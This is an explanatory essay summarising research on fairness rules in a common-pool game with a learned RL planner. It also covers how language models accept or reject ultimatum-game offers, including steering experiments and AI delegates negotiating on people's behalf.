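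*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project, in which four people depend on a common pool that starts at 200 and can never exceed that amount. In each round, a rule allocates money from the pool to the players. They keep as much as they like and return the rest, which grows before it goes back into the pool. The game ends if the pool runs out, or otherwise after 40 rounds, though players don't know this limit in advance.

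The simplest rules divided the whole pool in every round. The equal rule gave each of the four players a quarter, the proportional rule paid players in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round, and a mixed rule averaged the two. If the pool holds 200 and the players last returned 40, 30, 20 and 10, the equal rule gives each player 50, the proportional rule gives them 80, 60, 40 and 20, and the mixed rule gives them 65, 55, 45 and 35.

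| Rule | First player | Second player | Third player | Fourth player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mixed | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| Proportional | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games under rules of this kind. They built neural networks that imitated the players, and used these virtual players to train the planner. They then recruited 640 new people for 160 groups, and assigned 40 groups to each of the three simple rules and 40 to the learned planner.

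| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 36% or 55% |

The last figure depends on how one reads the paper. It reports that 65% of games lasted and that 55% "of these" still had all four players, which would be about 36% of all games. But 55% of the 26 games that lasted isn't a whole number, while 55% of all 40 is 22, so Koster and colleagues may have meant 55% of all games.

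Equal division, the most familiar fairness standard, did worst. It gave a player who returned nothing as much in the next round as one who returned everything, and the pool usually collapsed. Some players may have stopped returning money because they were selfish, and others because they resented supporting people who returned nothing, but the results don't distinguish between these motives.

The proportional rule failed in a different way, by compounding small differences between players. Someone who receives less has less to return, and so receives less again. If three players return half of what they get and the fourth returns 40%, the fourth player's allocation falls by a fifth each round relative to the others'. After ten rounds, it is only about 11% of theirs. Anyone who returns nothing in one round gets nothing from then on. A single remaining player was enough to keep a game going,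 so many of the games that lasted did not show stable cooperation among four people.

The learned planner gave players about two and a half times as much in total as the proportional rule did. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4 (0 means everyone gets the same). The planner adjusted its generosity to the amount left in the pool and gave less to players who kept too much for themselves. It often cut players off completely but usually let them back in soon afterwards, whereas exclusion under the proportional rule was typically permanent.

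This planner was rewarded only for the total payoff, not for making payoffs equal, but keeping more people in the game probably helped it reach a higher total. Among games that lasted to the end, those with higher totals were more equal under the planner and less equal under the proportional rule. Rewarding a planner only for the total can therefore give it an incentive to include everyone, but that incentive would disappear if one productive player could reach as high a total as four.

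The players could withhold money but couldn't leave for another group or choose a different rule. Exclusion doesn't count as refusal, because the rule decided who got nothing. To test participation, the researchers could offer each player a fixed payment to leave and see how large it had to be under each rule. If players accepted a smaller payment to leave the proportional rule than the learned one, even when they had earned the same so far under both, they would be responding to the rule and not just to their earnings.

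Koster and colleagues also studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that people could follow. It performed about as well as the planner and was more popular with the players. Popularity is useful evidence about whether people think a rule is fair, but it doesn't show whether they would stay, because three players out of four can vote for a rule that leaves the fourth worse off than if she had never joined.

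## Language models that accept or reject offers

Tłuczek and colleagues trained agents that had to learn from rewards alone which contracts to accept. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on much human writing about fairness before it receives an offer. Researchers can describe an ultimatum game to it in plain English and ask for an answer. Companies have also started to let such models negotiate for people, so a model's refusal puts those people's money at stake.

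### One offer out of 100

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), Fan, Murugan and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play the responder in the ultimatum game. They named the game in the prompt, told the model that the tokens had real monetary value, and spelled out what each player would get if it accepted or rejected. They tried offers from 10 to 90 tokens out of 100, with 40 simulated agents in each condition. Without further instructions, the model started to accept once the offer passed about 30 tokens.

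They then tried to move this threshold by giving the language model a persona, showing it worked examples, and steering it (altering its internal activations). The last column of the table shows the aversion to being behind (α) that a player in the Fehr-Schmidt model would need in order to have the same threshold.

| What the researchers added | Offer at which the model starts to accept | Matching α |
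|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30 | 0.75 |
| An altruistic persona | 10, the lowest offer tested | 0.125 or less |
| Six worked examples in which the responder rejects | About 40 | 2 |
| Six worked examples in which the responder accepts | About 10 | 0.125 |
| Steering, at the highest target | 60 | None |

The average estimate for people is 0.426. A few lines of text therefore made the model much more or much less tolerant of low offers than a typical person. The model still accepted offers above 40 after seeing six rejections, so it wasn't simply copying the examples.

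To steer the model, Fan and colleagues recorded its activations at one layer and trained a simple classifier to tell acceptances from rejections. The classifier gave them a direction in activation space, and adding more or less of it as the model answered made the model more or less likely to accept. They aimed for thresholds between 30 and 60, and the model's behaviour shifted accordingly, although the effect levelled off at the extremes. A model with a threshold of 60 would reject an equal split, which no value of α can explain.

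Fan and colleagues call this direction altruism because accepting a low offer benefits the proposer, but a responder who cares only about money would accept low offers too. The classifier may also have learned to track the size of the offer, which would separate the two groups just as well because the model mostly rejected small offers and accepted large ones. Steering might then make the model respond as if the offer were larger, without changing how much an unequal split affects its decision. Comparing its responses to an offer of 20 out of 40 and an offer of 20 out of 100 would help distinguish these possibilities.

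### Greedy, fair and selfless responders

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told each proposer and responder to be greedy, fair or selfless. They ran 2,700 games over how to split $10, using six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen 32B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. All six are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

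Two fair players always reached a deal. Greedy proposers reached one with selfless responders in 95% of games and with greedy responders in 93.7%. These figures are a poor measure of how often a model rejects a particular offer, because a proposer whose offer failed could try again, for up to five rounds in total. Waiting carried no penalty, so even a purely self-interested responder had reason to refuse the first few offers and hope for a better one.

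The models nearly always chose strategies that matched their instructions. Greedy proposers, for example, described their opening offer as greedy in 896 of 899 games. But they ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more that Yadav and colleagues had set as the norm for a greedy proposer. The researchers suspect that developers' training for cooperative behaviour makes the models less greedy, but they didn't test versions without that training.

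The researchers also asked some models to think about their own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions before acting. This seemed to bring behaviour closer to human norms, but most of the effect of this reasoning disappeared when the researchers accounted for their simulated games not being independent of one another. The effects of the assigned characters largely remained.

Telling a model to be greedy is different from telling it to make as much money as possible. Yadav and colleagues expected greedy responders to reject offers below 60%, which a money-maximiser wouldn't do in a one-off game. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, summarise earlier studies in which models rejected low offers unless researchers explicitly told them to act as rational maximisers. Their summary doesn't give the size of the fall in rejection rates.

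### Offers that shrink over ten rounds

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulates societies using language models and smaller programs that imitate those models. Each agent has a profile based on a respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The largest simulation, of how opinions spread, had a billion agents, but the repeated ultimatum game used only 300 pairs.

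When the agents played a single round, proposers offered 41.0 out of 100 on average, much as people do. Over ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. The rejection rate peaked at 19.0% in the seventh round, then dropped to about 2% by the tenth, despite the lower offers.

The deals became more reliable after the terms had become worse, which counts against the precondition claim, at least for these agents. The responders may have been bargaining rather than objecting to unfairness. Refusing in the seventh round can still lead to better offers later, which is no longer possible in the tenth. If the agents knew when the game would end, self-interest alone could explain why they stopped refusing.

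An average offer of 41 is also weak evidence that the agents reason about fairness as people do, because a model could have learned the usual human offer from its training text. In a related trust game, Guan and colleagues found that agents with the same kinds of profile sent different amounts depending on which model played them. They recommend treating such results as hypotheses to test on people.

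### Refusing with someone else's money

Unlike a person who rejects $2 out of $10 for themselves, a model that does so on someone's behalf gives up that other person's money. Suppose B sends a delegate that refuses anything below 30% of the surplus to deal with A, and A asks for a transfer of 1. B would get 2 by accepting, which is a quarter of the surplus, so the delegate refuses and B gets 1. If B cares only about money, the delegate has halved B's payoff by applying a standard B doesn't hold. A delegate with an altruistic persona could make the opposite mistake and accept terms that B would rather have refused.

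Like a responder's own refusals, the delegate's refusals could still benefit B if enough proposers know about them in advance. The delegate may also keep to its minimum more easily than B would, because it loses no money of its own by refusing. But A has to believe in that minimum, and has good reason to suspect a bluff if one line in a private prompt can change it from 30 to 10.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,505 people in the United States how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer out of 10. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so they were judging what other people would think. Some participants read about a human responder and others read about a language model deciding for a person.

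Overall, people rated the model's rejections about as appropriate as a human's. For offers of 0 to 2, they rated the model's rejections roughly 0.1 lower than a human's on a scale from −1 to 1. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the study could have missed a mild objection to models that refuse the worst offers.

When the model was the proposer, people considered it more appropriate to reject its generous offers than a human's, by 0.12 to 0.17 for offers of 6 or more. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a delegate being too generous at the expense of the person it represents. If so, it is a little odd that they didn't clearly object to a delegate refusing 2 out of 10, which also costs that person money. Perhaps they assumed the person would have refused too.

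In a separate experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom judged splits that the recipient couldn't reject. They considered low offers less appropriate from a model than from a human. People may therefore hold a delegate to a stricter standard when it sets the terms than when it responds to them.

The participants in both experiments judged as outsiders and lost nothing if a model refused an offer. To find out what people want from a model acting on their behalf, researchers could let participants set the minimum offer it will accept, pay them according to the result, and ask afterwards whether they regretted any refusals.

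### Rules for agents that negotiate

Agents that represent different people can already exchange messages through shared standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol. The protocol governs how messages travel but does not ensure that the deals are good. Albayaydh and Zhao propose adding negotiation rules that specify, for example, whose turn it is, how much there is to divide and the deadline. A program between the agents checks their messages and sends back any that break the rules.

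The experiment used two Llama models, with 30 trials per condition. Two agents had to divide 100 units of good X and 100 of good Y. The first agent valued X at 2 per unit and Y at 1, and the second valued X at 1 and Y at 2. Each agent would get a total value of 150 if they split both goods equally, but 200 if each took all of the good it preferred.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
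| Agreements in free conversation | 90% | 93% |
| Agreements with rules and checking | 100% | 100% |
| Share of possible value in free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Share of possible value with rules and checking | 78% | 83% |

The last two rows count only trials that ended in agreement. In free conversation, the agents did about as well as if they had split everything equally. They missed a deal that would have been just as equal and better for both.

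Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The highest-value bidder won every time with both models. The larger model's winning bid exactly equaled the item's value to the bidder in all 30 trials, but the smaller model's did in only 1, so not every model follows the incentive in an incentive-compatible auction. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. The researchers also planned to test models from at least two companies and negotiations between different models, but the completed tests include neither.

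Scoring software can miscount refusals. In one run of 30 free conversations, it recorded three failures. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two were agreements the software hadn't recognised. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counter-offer.

The proposed rules include a message for rejecting an offer and leaving. The completed tests measured agreement, value and honest bidding, so they don't show whether unfair terms make agents leave more often. The bargaining rules also don't compare an offer with what an agent would get without a deal (its outside option), so a deal that leaves the agent worse off could pass the check. A designer could add that comparison, but the checking program would need to know each agent's outside option, which agents often have reason to hide.

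An experiment on leaving a group could keep an agent's own gain fixed and vary only what its partner gets. Suppose an agent can earn 1 alone or 1.2 in a group, where its partner gets either 1.2 or 4.8. If the agent leaves more often when the partner gets 4.8, its own payoff can't explain the difference. The same design would work for testing when agents decline a contract.

### Why did the model refuse?

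A model might reject an offer of 20 because people in its training text reject such offers. Fan and colleagues found that the recognisable concepts most active inside the model as it played concerned payoffs, game theory and the language of bargaining, with a lower-ranked one concerning research experiments. This is consistent with the model recognising a famous experiment and reproducing how people behave in it. But the prompt named the game and described an experiment, so these concepts would probably have been active whether or not the model was imitating people.

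Researchers could test for recall by presenting the same payoffs as an unfamiliar dispute, such as two farms sharing the water from a new well. They could also invent a variant of the game and run it on people and models before publishing anything about it. If a model refuses the offers people refuse only in the famous version, it is probably repeating what it has read. A model that also matches people in the new one has learned something more general from human writing.

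The model may also be complying with a role, which is easier to demonstrate. In a gambling task, Fan and colleagues gave the model a persona that slightly likes taking risks. The model then began choosing a 50% chance of 20 to 25 tokens over a guaranteed 50, even though a win would have paid less. "Barely" in place of "slightly" had no effect. The model seems to have followed the description with little regard for the payoffs. Something similar may happen when a model plays a fair-minded responder.

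To test this, researchers could keep the offer the same and assign roles unrelated to sharing, such as an accountant or a warehouse manager. They could also make refusal interfere with the model's task, for instance by letting it exchange the tokens for computing time it needs to finish. If the model then stopped refusing, its earlier refusals were probably role-play that had no consequences for its task.

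Asking a model for its reasons is unlikely to establish why it accepted or rejected an offer. Yadav and colleagues had three people judge whether the models' stated reasoning fitted their assigned characters, and the judges often disagreed. GPT-4o judged the same cases, and for responders its verdicts barely correlated with the human ones.

If a refusal comes from a stable policy, a threshold measured in one setting should predict behaviour in others. The unprompted Llama model's threshold of 30% matches an α of 0.75, and in the running example a B with that α accepts a transfer of up to 0.8. The model should therefore accept 0.7 and refuse 0.9, whether the prompt calls the payment a transfer, a fee or a share of the profits. The results so far give little reason to expect such consistency, since a persona or six examples can move the threshold by 20 tokens or more. To know what a delegate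 will refuse, a planner would have to test that particular model with the exact prompt it will use.
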